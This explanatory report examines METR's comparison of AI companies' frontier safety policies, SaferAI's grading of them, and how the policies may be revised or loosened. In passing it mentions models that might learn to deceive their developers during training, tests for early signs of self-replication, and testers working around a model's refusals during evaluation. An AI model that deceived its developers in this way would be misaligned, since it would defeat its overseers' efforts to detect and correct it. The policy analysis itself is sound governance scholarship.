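# METR's comparison of frontier AI safety policies and how those policies may be changed

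## What is a frontier safety policy, and how did METR come to promote the idea?

A frontier safety policy is an AI company's written plan for testing its most capable models for severe risks and responding to the risks it finds. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The idea took shape in 2023, largely through the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Since August 2024, METR has also published a comparison of these policies, including how each company may change its own.

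METR is short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave the centre and took its present name on 4 December, according to *Updates*, METR's dated list of its posts. Its writing on safety policies that autumn therefore appeared under the name ARC Evals. METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

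### A bioweapon example

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which METR posted on 26 September 2023, uses bioweapons as an example. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous bioweapon today, and everyone else is protected in large part because that expertise is scarce. A future language model might remove that protection by walking a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols in detail.

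A company with a safety policy names that ability in advance as a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which it must have stronger safeguards. It then needs a test that would reveal the ability. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) used the standard of whether access to the model would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people can already do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic planned to work out the tests with biosecurity experts. It conceded that such tests are hard to design and that people still disagreed about which threats to test for.

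If the model crosses the threshold, METR's example calls for two safeguards. The company must prevent any user, inside or outside the firm, from getting the model's help with a weapon. It can do this by monitoring use, restricting use or training the model to refuse. The company must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who has them can run the model without any of those restrictions.

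A company has to pause when a safeguard is missing. If it cannot prevent misuse, nobody can use the model, including the company's own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it has to secure the weights as well as it can and stop developing further models with the same ability until its security is good enough. With both safeguards working, the company can continue, and METR expected the same biological skill to bring large benefits in medical research.

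### The post of September 2023

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, but in its announcement it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework behind the idea. Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of that framework, which Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for pathogens. Anthropic put Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic left level 4 undefined and promised to define the tests for it before training any level 3 model. It also committed to pausing whenever its ability to scale up its models exceeded its ability to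 meet the safety requirements.

In its post, METR defined an RSP as a policy that states how capable a system the developer can safely handle with its current protective measures, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying AI systems or scaling up their capabilities until those measures improve. "Scaling" includes better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as well as larger training runs, so a company could not avoid its policy by improving an old model instead of training a new one.

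METR thought a good RSP should have five components. Limits are the observations that would show it is, or might well be, unsafe to continue. Protections are the aspects of the company's current safeguards that are needed to contain catastrophic risk. Evaluation covers the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly. Response covers whether the company is ready to pause if a model passes a limit and the safeguards cannot be improved quickly enough. Accountability covers how outsiders can criticise the policy and check that the company follows it, and requires that changes to the policy not be rushed or opaque.

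The bioweapon case is among the milder ones METR had in mind. For a model that could cause human extinction, or one that could automate AI research and so hasten the arrival of such a model, METR thought adequate protection might require scientific advances whose timing nobody could predict. An RSP might then commit the company to pause indefinitely.

METR gave three reasons for promoting the idea, of which the most politically important was that people who disagree about AI's dangers could both support it. People who expect AI to be extremely dangerous and people who think it is too early to worry can both accept a rule that makes a pause in development depend on test results, because the first group expects the results to require a pause and the second expects them to allow development to continue. This only works if the tests are reliable, and METR admitted that the science of testing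 for catastrophic risk was very new and might miss warning signs or produce constant false alarms.

The other two reasons are more practical. One is that writing an RSP forces a company to go beyond general caution and specify which abilities its present safeguards cannot handle, which tests matter most, and which protections it must improve to keep scaling. The other is that RSPs would give the world practice for binding rules. METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that third parties would compare and criticise the policies, and that regulators could eventually draw on field-tested procedures and the people who had run them. It expected outsiders to demand higher standards than companies set for themselves. It also worried that cautious companies would slow down while others rushed ahead, and suggested an escape clause for that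 case.

Four people did much to shape RSPs. METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter, who later became METR's president, for help with framing and language. In AXRP's interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, who led METR, described its policy work as recommending which mitigations should follow from which evaluation results. Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, spent months in 2023 helping to get RSPs adopted. In his essay *We're not ready* (27 October 2023), he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The people who devised the policies thus had close ties to Anthropic, the first company to adopt one, though that does not make their arguments wrong.

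### The edit of October 2023

The post METR now hosts differs from the one it first published, but the original summary is still available in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong. In that summary, METR called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe, and a "pragmatic middle ground" between people who want a moratorium and people who see no cause for concern yet.

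Readers who did want a moratorium, or at least strong regulation, took this badly. Akash Wasil replied that October to *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended RSPs as a necessary first step. Wasil feared that policymakers would come away with far too favourable an impression of RSPs. A good RSP, Wasil argued, would name particular tests, scores and responses, but the existing ones were closer to a promise to work things out later. Wasil also objected to the framing, which placed supporters of a moratorium at one extreme of a spectrum and made their proposals look unrealistic. Wasil did not oppose the testing itself, and would have had more sympathy for RSPs if they had been offered as a useful stopgap alongside a call for licensing or a moratorium.

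On 26 October METR revised the post to say that widespread adoption of high-quality RSPs would significantly reduce risk compared with business as usual, but that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient to contain the risks. METR described RSPs as a first step that companies could take themselves and said it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". A footnote explained that readers had worried the post could be misread as saying that RSPs could replace regulation, or that a conditional pause was as good as an immediate one even if the world could achieve an immediate pause globally and reliably.

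METR also made smaller changes in the same direction. It replaced "middle ground" with "broad appeal" and added to the summary the condition that the evaluations be sufficiently accurate. It had first written that adopting an RSP should be a reliable signal that a developer "will in fact" recognise danger and react. In the new version, an RSP should "ideally" give that signal, and only about the likelihood of such a reaction. The summary of the five components kept the same wording. METR's corrections to its claims about RSPs addressed Wasil's worry about the message but not the worry about vague policies.

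Christiano had taken much the same position two days earlier, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He argued that companies were unlikely to adopt RSPs universally or submit to adequate oversight, and that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He supported RSPs because he thought they would make effective regulation more likely, and would otherwise have had serious reservations. Karnofsky went further the day after the edit. He wrote that if the world shared his view of the risks, there would be a global pause backed by regulation, and that RSPs were a compromise with people who did not share that view.

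### The objection from risk management

The day before METR's edit, the forum writer simeon_c (2023) made a more technical criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, arguing that other dangerous industries already had a better method. In ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, by likelihood and severity. It then lists everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and adds safeguards until the estimates fall below the agreed level. For instance, American nuclear regulators require reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one instance of core damage in 10,000 years.

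An RSP links an ability to a set of safeguards, but it doesn't state how likely a catastrophe remains once those safeguards are in place. For example, Anthropic's level 3 security standard aimed to make theft of the weights unlikely for criminals and expensive for states, so a determined government might still succeed. Anthropic's policy didn't estimate the resulting danger, and simeon_c argued that without an estimate nobody can judge whether the standard is strict enough. The essay proposed renaming RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments", stating openly that nobody could show them to be sufficient, and asking a panel of forecasters and risk experts to publish annual probabilities of theft, misuse and catastrophic accident.

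The defenders conceded much of this. Christiano had already called Anthropic's tests extremely rough, questioned the word "responsible", and guessed that a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold, which could still leave private companies imposing a 1 percent risk of extinction. The defenders argued for starting with concrete thresholds, however crude, because outsiders could criticize and improve them, which they could not do with a vague promise of future safety. Karnofsky added that the best regulation would be very hard to design, so it made sense for someone to make a first attempt and learn from its failures. simeon_c reasonably objected that no one had shown that a framework of this kind could improve substantially within the few years that might be available.

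simeon_c was right about the problem, and it has not been fixed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies and found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its promises. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. It is less certain that estimating the probability of catastrophe, as engineers do for reactors, would solve the problem. Reactor estimates rest on decades of engineering knowledge, and simeon_c's own essay stresses that large language models are much less well understood. An estimate for a model might be little more than a guess, though being unable to produce one is also a reason for caution. Later work has tried to combine the two approaches. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance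 Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compared company policies with international risk-management standards and looked for what each could borrow from the other.

### From one company to sixteen

The British government took up the idea on 27 October 2023, the day after METR's edit, when it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide for AI companies. The guide described the same mechanism under the name "responsible capability scaling", in which companies set thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each, and are prepared to pause if the mitigations are not ready. Britain had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it was hosting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Anthropic replied with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, in which it hoped that general adoption would start a "race to the top", with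 firms competing to solve safety problems because they would have to solve them to keep scaling.

The larger step came at the next summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Those that had not yet published a safety framework promised to do so, with thresholds due by the summit in France in early 2025. In the most extreme case, the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Barnes welcomed the agreement on METR's behalf as a step towards international "red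 lines".

The Seoul wording moved a little towards simeon_c's side of the argument, since companies had to explain when a severe risk would become intolerable, as well as which abilities would trigger new safeguards. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company was to set its own thresholds, taking advice from governments "as appropriate". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would obviously need regulation alongside them. By February 2025 the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed more organisations that had joined the original sixteen.

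## What does METR's comparison measure, and what did it find?

METR first compared frontier safety policies in August 2024, when only three companies had published detailed ones. It called the comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), or *Common Elements* for short, and has since revised it three times.

METR identifies elements that the policies seem to share, such as a commitment to stop deploying a model whose safeguards are inadequate. It defines each element in a sentence or two, explains why it matters, and reprints the matching passages from each company's policy. Since March 2025 it has also counted the policies that contain each element and named the companies. METR treats each element as either present or absent in a policy, and doesn't grade the passages or rank the companies.

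In a footnote to the December 2025 edition, METR calls the report "descriptive, not prescriptive" and says it does not represent METR's recommendations. In the 2023 post, by contrast, METR set out what a good RSP should contain. The choice of elements still favours METR's original idea, because METR drew them from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic had written its policy in the spirit of METR's framework. In March 2025 METR checked whether nine newer policies had the same elements. The table would have had no row for an idea that appeared only in the newer policies.

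### The four editions

The August 2024 edition has eight elements:

- the threats a policy covers, with a capability threshold for each
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting development and deployment
- efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing
- the timing and frequency of tests
- accountability
- updating the policy over time

METR calls the testing effort "capability elicitation". A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still be able to carry them out, so testers who don't work around the refusals will underestimate what it can do.

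METR updated the document in November 2024, keeping the same three companies and eight elements. Anthropic had rewritten its policy in October, so METR replaced the quotations from it. Under accountability, the August edition quotes only one sentence from Anthropic, about external audits at a future, more dangerous level of capability. The November edition has a long list, including a named officer responsible for the policy, anonymous reporting of breaches, and a roughly annual outside review of whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures. METR also had to revise its account of the biological risk. In August it wrote that language models were not substantially more useful to would-be bioweapon makers than a search engine. By November OpenAI had rated two of its models, o1-preview and o1-mini, as medium risk because they could help experts plan the production of known biological threats.

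In March 2025, METR added nine companies: Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and Magic, which builds coding models. It also renamed the first element "capability thresholds" and split the halting element into one for deployment and one for development, which brought the number of elements to nine. The split is useful because the two halts address different dangers. In METR's bioweapon example, halting deployment addresses misuse by users, while halting development addresses theft of the weights. Another reason METR gives for halting development is that a model might be learning to deceive its developers, a problem METR thinks they can detect and correct only during training.

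METR compared twelve policies, but twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then. In an older version of its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR named six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR also left out IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices. An element found in "all twelve" policies is therefore common to every company with a policy, but not necessarily to the whole industry.

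The fourth edition, published on 9 December 2025, covers the same companies and elements, and its main addition is legal text. For all nine elements, METR quotes the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. For every element except halting development and capability elicitation, it also quotes SB 53, the California law that requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. METR warns that a gap between a policy and a legal rule does not prove a violation, since the company may fall outside the rule, the rule may not yet be in force, or the company may keep a separate document for compliance.

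### The counts

The table gives the number of policies, out of twelve, in which METR found each element.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Change in companies listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | None |
| Model weight security | 11 | 11 | None |
| Deployment mitigations | 11 | 12 | Cohere added |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI added |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Nvidia added |
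| Capability elicitation | 7 | 7 | None |
| Evaluation frequency | 9 | 9 | Meta added, xAI removed |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | xAI and Nvidia added |
| Update policy | 12 | 12 | None |

In March 2025, the only element METR found in all twelve policies was a provision for updating them. This is also among the easiest elements to include, because a sentence saying that the company expects to revise its policy is enough. By December, every policy also had deployment mitigations and some form of accountability.

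Commitments to halt development or deployment, which could cost a company the most, are less common. METR lists only six companies with conditions for halting both, and they are the same six in both editions: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions for halting deployment only, Magic and Nvidia have them for development only, and Cohere has neither. Yet METR concludes that if safeguards fall short, "the frameworks commit to halting development and/or deployment", as though this were true of all twelve.

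Some of the increase since March probably comes from how METR read the policies, not from new commitments. In December, METR was still quoting passages in which Cohere described its framework as the first published version and Meta described its own as a first iteration. METR nevertheless added Cohere to the companies it counted under deployment mitigations, and Meta to those under evaluation frequency. xAI is different because it had replaced its draft with a final policy in August 2025. An increase of one or two companies in a category is therefore weak evidence that the industry's policies have improved.

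### What counting leaves out

METR's comparison can count a vague statement the same way as a firm commitment. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, and to stay paused until it can. METR lists both Microsoft and Nvidia under halting development, although the Nvidia passage mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" and doesn't say what would make a pause necessary. METR also lists xAI under halting deployment, because xAI's policy allows deployment only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. These limits are specific, but the second would allow a model that was dishonest 49 percent of the time.

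The counts can also stay the same when a company changes what it has promised. METR lists OpenAI under halting deployment in both editions. OpenAI's original framework, which METR quoted in March 2025, allowed it to deploy only models whose risk after mitigation was "medium" or below. In the passages the December edition quotes from OpenAI's newer framework, a procedure replaces this limit. An advisory group can find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

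Policies with similar provisions may also impose very different duties. METR lists nine policies under evaluation frequency. Microsoft runs preliminary tests on its most capable models at least every six months. Naver aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Magic promised to build a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. G42 will presume that a model is below a threshold if it does worse on public benchmarks than another company's model that has already been judged safe in that respect. All four rules concern when to test, but a reader can infer little from the count of nine about how soon any of the companies would notice a dangerous ability.

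Thresholds have the same problem. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), written for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collected the main criticisms of the early policies. One was that reasonable observers could disagree about what counted as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon, the phrase OpenAI used to define its threshold. Another was that the policies differed too much for outsiders to compare them. Pistillo wanted standards bodies to agree on a list of precursor abilities, the components of a dangerous capability, so that every company would measure the same things. A shared list would make a count like METR's more informative, since two policies with a threshold for the same ability would then have much more nearly the same threshold.

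### Studies that grade the policies

Like METR, the UK AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have described the policies without scoring them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, is the most detailed attempt at grading. It scores the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which is close to the standard simeon_c had wanted in 2023.

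The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A policy gets 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions and 100 percent if it meets the criterion to the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two more checked it for consistency. The researchers published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company can see exactly which judgements it disagrees with.

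Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, G42 with 24, Meta with 21, Google DeepMind with 20, Microsoft and Amazon with 18 each, xAI and Nvidia with 16 each, Magic with 11, Naver with 10 and Cohere with 8. The median was 18 percent, and a company that copied its peers' best provision on every criterion would have scored 51. The researchers chose a demanding standard, and low scores are expected in a field this young. The gap between 18 and 51 is harder to excuse, because other AI companies had already written the better provisions.

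In December 2025, six companies had all nine of METR's elements, and they were the same six that had both kinds of halting condition. Stelling and colleagues scored these six differently, from 18 percent for Microsoft to 34 percent for Anthropic. The two assessments differ more on accountability. METR found it in every policy, but Stelling and colleagues gave a median score of 20 percent for governance. Nine companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and none of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

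Grading also shows changes that don't appear in METR's tally. xAI's draft policy had specific capability thresholds, but its final version of August 2025 did not. The month before, xAI had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack ability. METR still counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific in later versions without a clear justification.

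The researchers acknowledge that they graded whether a policy describes a process and could not judge how good the process is. A company could score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything. Naver got 90 percent for board oversight, as much as OpenAI, largely because its policy gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee. A policy's text also doesn't show whether the company follows it. xAI had promised to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports them.

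Rankings also depend on what evidence the graders consider. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a site that rates AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. They differ because Stelling and colleagues scored only the policies, while AI Lab Watch also considers other evidence, such as published safety research. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, which came third, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The scores are more informative than METR's counts about how strong the commitments are, but they rely much more on judgement.

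### Changes since December 2025

As of 23 November 2026, METR had not listed a newer edition on its updates page, so the December 2025 counts were almost a year old. At least one of the twelve policies has changed substantially since then. Anthropic released version 3 of its RSP in February 2026, and by June METR's index, *Published company policies*, listed version 3.1. Neither the December counts nor the SaferAI scores cover the new policy. Anthropic also published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues graded the RSP because they considered it more comprehensive.

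## What do the twelve policies say about how they may be changed?

METR found an update provision in all twelve policies in March 2025, and again in December. The March edition defined this provision as an intention to update the policy periodically, "with protocols detailing how this will be done". In METR's examples of updates, a company might start testing for another danger, such as misalignment or help with nuclear weapons, improve its tests or its plans for safeguards, or make its commitments more concrete. All four editions use these examples, and each would widen a policy or make it more precise.

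The passages that METR quotes from the twelve policies in December 2025 differ widely. In the table below, a dash means that the quoted passage doesn't cover the point, although the company may cover it elsewhere.

| Company | Who proposes or approves a change | What prompts a review | How often | What the company publishes, and when | Does the passage mention loosening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
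| Anthropic | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves, consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | – | – | New version before the change takes effect, with a change log | No, but a footnote METR omits does |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group recommends; standard decision process follows | – | At least yearly | – | No, but OpenAI has a competitor clause |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version | Grounds to believe that the policy's adequacy, or adherence to it, has suffered | At least yearly | – | No |
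| Magic | Board approves, with outside advice | Public evidence that more capable models are safe | – | – | Yes: the threshold may rise |
| Naver | – | Advances in technology | "Continuously" | – | No |
| Meta | – | Developments in technology and in understanding of its risks and benefits | – | – | No |
| G42 | Governance board proposes; executive committee approves | A model reaching a threshold; new standards or capabilities | External review yearly, internal reviews more often | – | No |
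| Cohere | – | New best practices | – | – | No |
| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews | Advances in evaluation and mitigation | Every six months | Updates on adoption, "where appropriate" | Yes: requirements may go |
| Amazon | – | Significant technological developments | At least yearly | – | No |
| xAI | – | New risk-management strategies | – | Intends to publish updates, with no date | No |
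| Nvidia | – | New findings, threats and industry advances | "Regularly" | – | No |

### Provisions without a protocol

Five of the provisions don't specify who would decide on a change or how often the policy will be reviewed. Naver will update its framework "continuously", and Nvidia will review its own "regularly". Meta expects to update its framework, Cohere will do so as it develops new best practices, and xAI intends to publish updates. An outsider would struggle to show that any of these companies had broken its promise, unless it never revised its policy.

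The other seven policies at least name a decision-maker or set a fixed interval, which is a modest standard for a protocol. If METR had counted only those seven, updating would have tied with capability elicitation as the least common element in December.

Two of the provisions also improved between March and December, although METR's count stayed at twelve. In the passages METR quoted in March, OpenAI called its risk thresholds speculative and said it would refine them. Google DeepMind expected its framework to "evolve substantially" and promised to publish substantive revisions as appropriate, but neither company gave a schedule. By December both had committed to a review at least once a year, which raised the number of provisions with a protocol from five to seven. However, Google DeepMind's new passage no longer includes the promise to publish revisions.

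xAI went the other way. Its draft of February 2025 included a plan to release an updated version within three months. The final policy came out in August, about three months late, and its update provision has no deadline.

### Who decides, and when

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, the same two officers decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, so without the board they could also relax the rules they were applying. Magic also requires board approval, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety.

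At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which goes through the company's standard decision-making process. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on safeguards, and presumably also on the rules for them. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates before the company adopts them, but it is unclear whether the officer can reject one.

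Of the twelve companies, only G42 promises in its update provision to have an external review each year of whether its policy is adequate. The review compares G42's practices with industry standards. Anthropic's yearly external review covers only its compliance with its policy.

G42 also commits to defining a more advanced capability threshold, with stronger safeguards, once a model reaches an existing one. Most of the other provisions don't require a company to change its policy. For example, OpenAI promises to "review and potentially update" its framework each year, and Microsoft promises an "explicit discussion" every six months.

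A yearly review may come too late if models improve quickly, and three companies partly address this by tying reviews to events. Google DeepMind will act sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Amazon will update its framework as needed after significant technological developments. G42 will hold extra internal reviews when standards change or its models become more capable.

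Nine of the provisions do not cover publication, although companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published their revised frameworks. Only Anthropic promises to publish a new version before it takes effect and to record the differences in a change log. It sets no minimum notice, so critics might have only a day to object. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allowed the company to publish a change on the day it took effect.

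### Changes that weaken a policy

METR's examples of updates all strengthen a policy, but two of the provisions it quotes also allow a policy to be weakened. Magic may raise the benchmark score that triggers its full set of dangerous-capability tests if public evidence shows that models above that score can spread freely without posing a significant catastrophic risk. It may also switch to different benchmarks. Microsoft expects that advances in the science of evaluation and risk mitigation may add requirements to its framework or "remove the need for existing requirements".

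Magic and Microsoft tie loosening to evidence about danger and how to control it. This is reasonable in principle, because a company that sets a threshold before it understands the risk may set it too low. A competitor clause, by contrast, lets a company relax its commitments if rivals go ahead without similar safeguards, even if its own model is as dangerous as before. METR suggested an escape clause for roughly this situation in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted one, but METR doesn't quote either in its section on updating.

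OpenAI's clause is in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it judged a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder reported that the clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to a rival only if overall risk doesn't increase. That could be a strict limit, but it depends on OpenAI's own estimate of the overall risk.

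### Anthropic's emergency clause and its replacement

In the August 2024 edition, METR quoted Anthropic's original update provision from 2023. Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new safety level or slightly modifying its tests. But it could envisage a "substantial loosening" of its restrictions in "a situation of extreme emergency".

Anthropic's example of such an emergency was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it. AI would also have to be useful in stopping that state. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make the case publicly as far as possible.

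In the November 2024 edition, METR leaves out the clause and quotes only the new procedure of board approval, publication and a change log. Anthropic had replaced the clause with a footnote to the sentence on board approval. METR quotes that sentence but not the footnote, so someone comparing the two editions would probably conclude that Anthropic had given up the exception.

The footnote covers a case where another AI developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

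Anthropic could invoke the footnote much more easily than the emergency clause. The emergency clause required a likely and imminent catastrophe, whereas the footnote requires only a serious risk from another developer, which could be an ordinary commercial rival. Anthropic also dropped the condition that it would consult governments before acting. Its reason for loosening its restrictions would now be that its own restraint would no longer make much difference, rather than that AI could help to prevent a disaster.

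*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post from the time, compares the two clauses. It accepts the idea behind the footnote but objects that the reasoning covers only a developer that stays behind the leaders, which may well add little risk. A careful developer trying to win a race against reckless ones might add a great deal of risk, and could still be right to do so if that reduced the total. The post therefore argues that the size of Anthropic's own contribution shouldn't decide the matter. It also calls for a blunter admission than the footnote promises, such as an estimate of how many casualties per year to expect because of Anthropic.

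Anthropic's change log for October 2024 doesn't mention the replacement. The log covers only "the most notable changes", but in the accompanying policy Anthropic promises to record "any differences from the prior draft". By either standard, the log should have included a change to the conditions for weakening the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still has the competitor clause in a footnote to the sentence on board approval. METR quotes this version in December 2025 and again leaves out the footnote. METR seems to drop footnotes from its quotations routinely, so it may not have singled this one out. Still, a reader of METR's comparison would not learn from the section on updating that Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards.

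Anthropic has also loosened its policy without using either clause. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval for comprehensive assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It said the biological and chemical threats it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to allow than theft of the weights. Anthropic recorded both changes in its log, so outsiders could at least dispute the reasons.

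### What the law requires

METR lists two legal rules alongside the companies' provisions. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory must assess its framework's adequacy and its own adherence to the framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined either, or will do so. It must then make any appropriate update without undue delay, with a version number, a date and a change log that explains how and why the framework changed.

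Google DeepMind's provision has the same 12-month limit and two-part assessment as the Code, and the same early trigger in almost the same words. The company probably took them from the Code or one of its drafts. If so, regulation has already improved at least one of the twelve provisions.

Under the Code, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to a new version of its framework within five business days of confirming it. The public may see much less, because the signatory has to publish only a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

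California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. The framework must describe how the developer will revise it, including any criteria that trigger an update. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This timing rule is weaker than Anthropic's May 2025 promise, because a company could follow its revised framework for a month before publishing it.

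These are mostly rules about procedure and disclosure. In the passages METR quotes, neither the AI Office nor California has to approve a change before it takes effect. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its framework, so breaking a commitment is unlawful while it is in the framework. But a developer that finds a commitment too burdensome can remove it and publish its reasons. The developer must still have a framework that covers the subjects the law lists, but the passages on updating don't set a minimum standard for its thresholds or safeguards.

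The Code limits the content of a change somewhat more, because a signatory has to keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art". A company that dropped a safeguard its competitors had all adopted might struggle to meet that standard. But METR notes, in guidance accompanying an example framework, that the Code doesn't prescribe particular risk tiers or the safeguards for each. A company could therefore change its tiers and still argue that its approach was state of the art. Whether that argument succeeded would depend largely on how strictly the AI Office read the phrase.

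The legal rules may also apply to different documents than those METR compares. Anthropic addresses California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers SB 53 and the EU AI Act, and OpenAI expects to update it as its processes and the regulations change. If the compliance document is what legally counts as a company's framework, the company could probably rewrite its better-known voluntary policy without triggering the law's rules on updates, as long as the compliance document stayed accurate.

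### METR's example framework

METR included its own update procedure in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical AI developer. It based the template mainly on the Code of Practice and partly on *Common Elements*, and last updated it on 13 August 2025.

The template has a section called "Updating this framework", which follows the Code's rules on yearly assessments, change logs and access for the AI Office. It also sets out what would count as grounds for an earlier assessment:

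- a planned change in how the company develops models that could foreseeably make their risks unacceptable
- a serious incident or near miss, involving the company's own models or similar ones, that suggests the risks are unacceptable
- a material change in the risks, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective or a model has gained new abilities

The adequacy check covers how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. The adherence check covers every time the company failed to follow the framework, and why. If the company suspects it will fail to follow the framework in future, it has to plan how to put that right.

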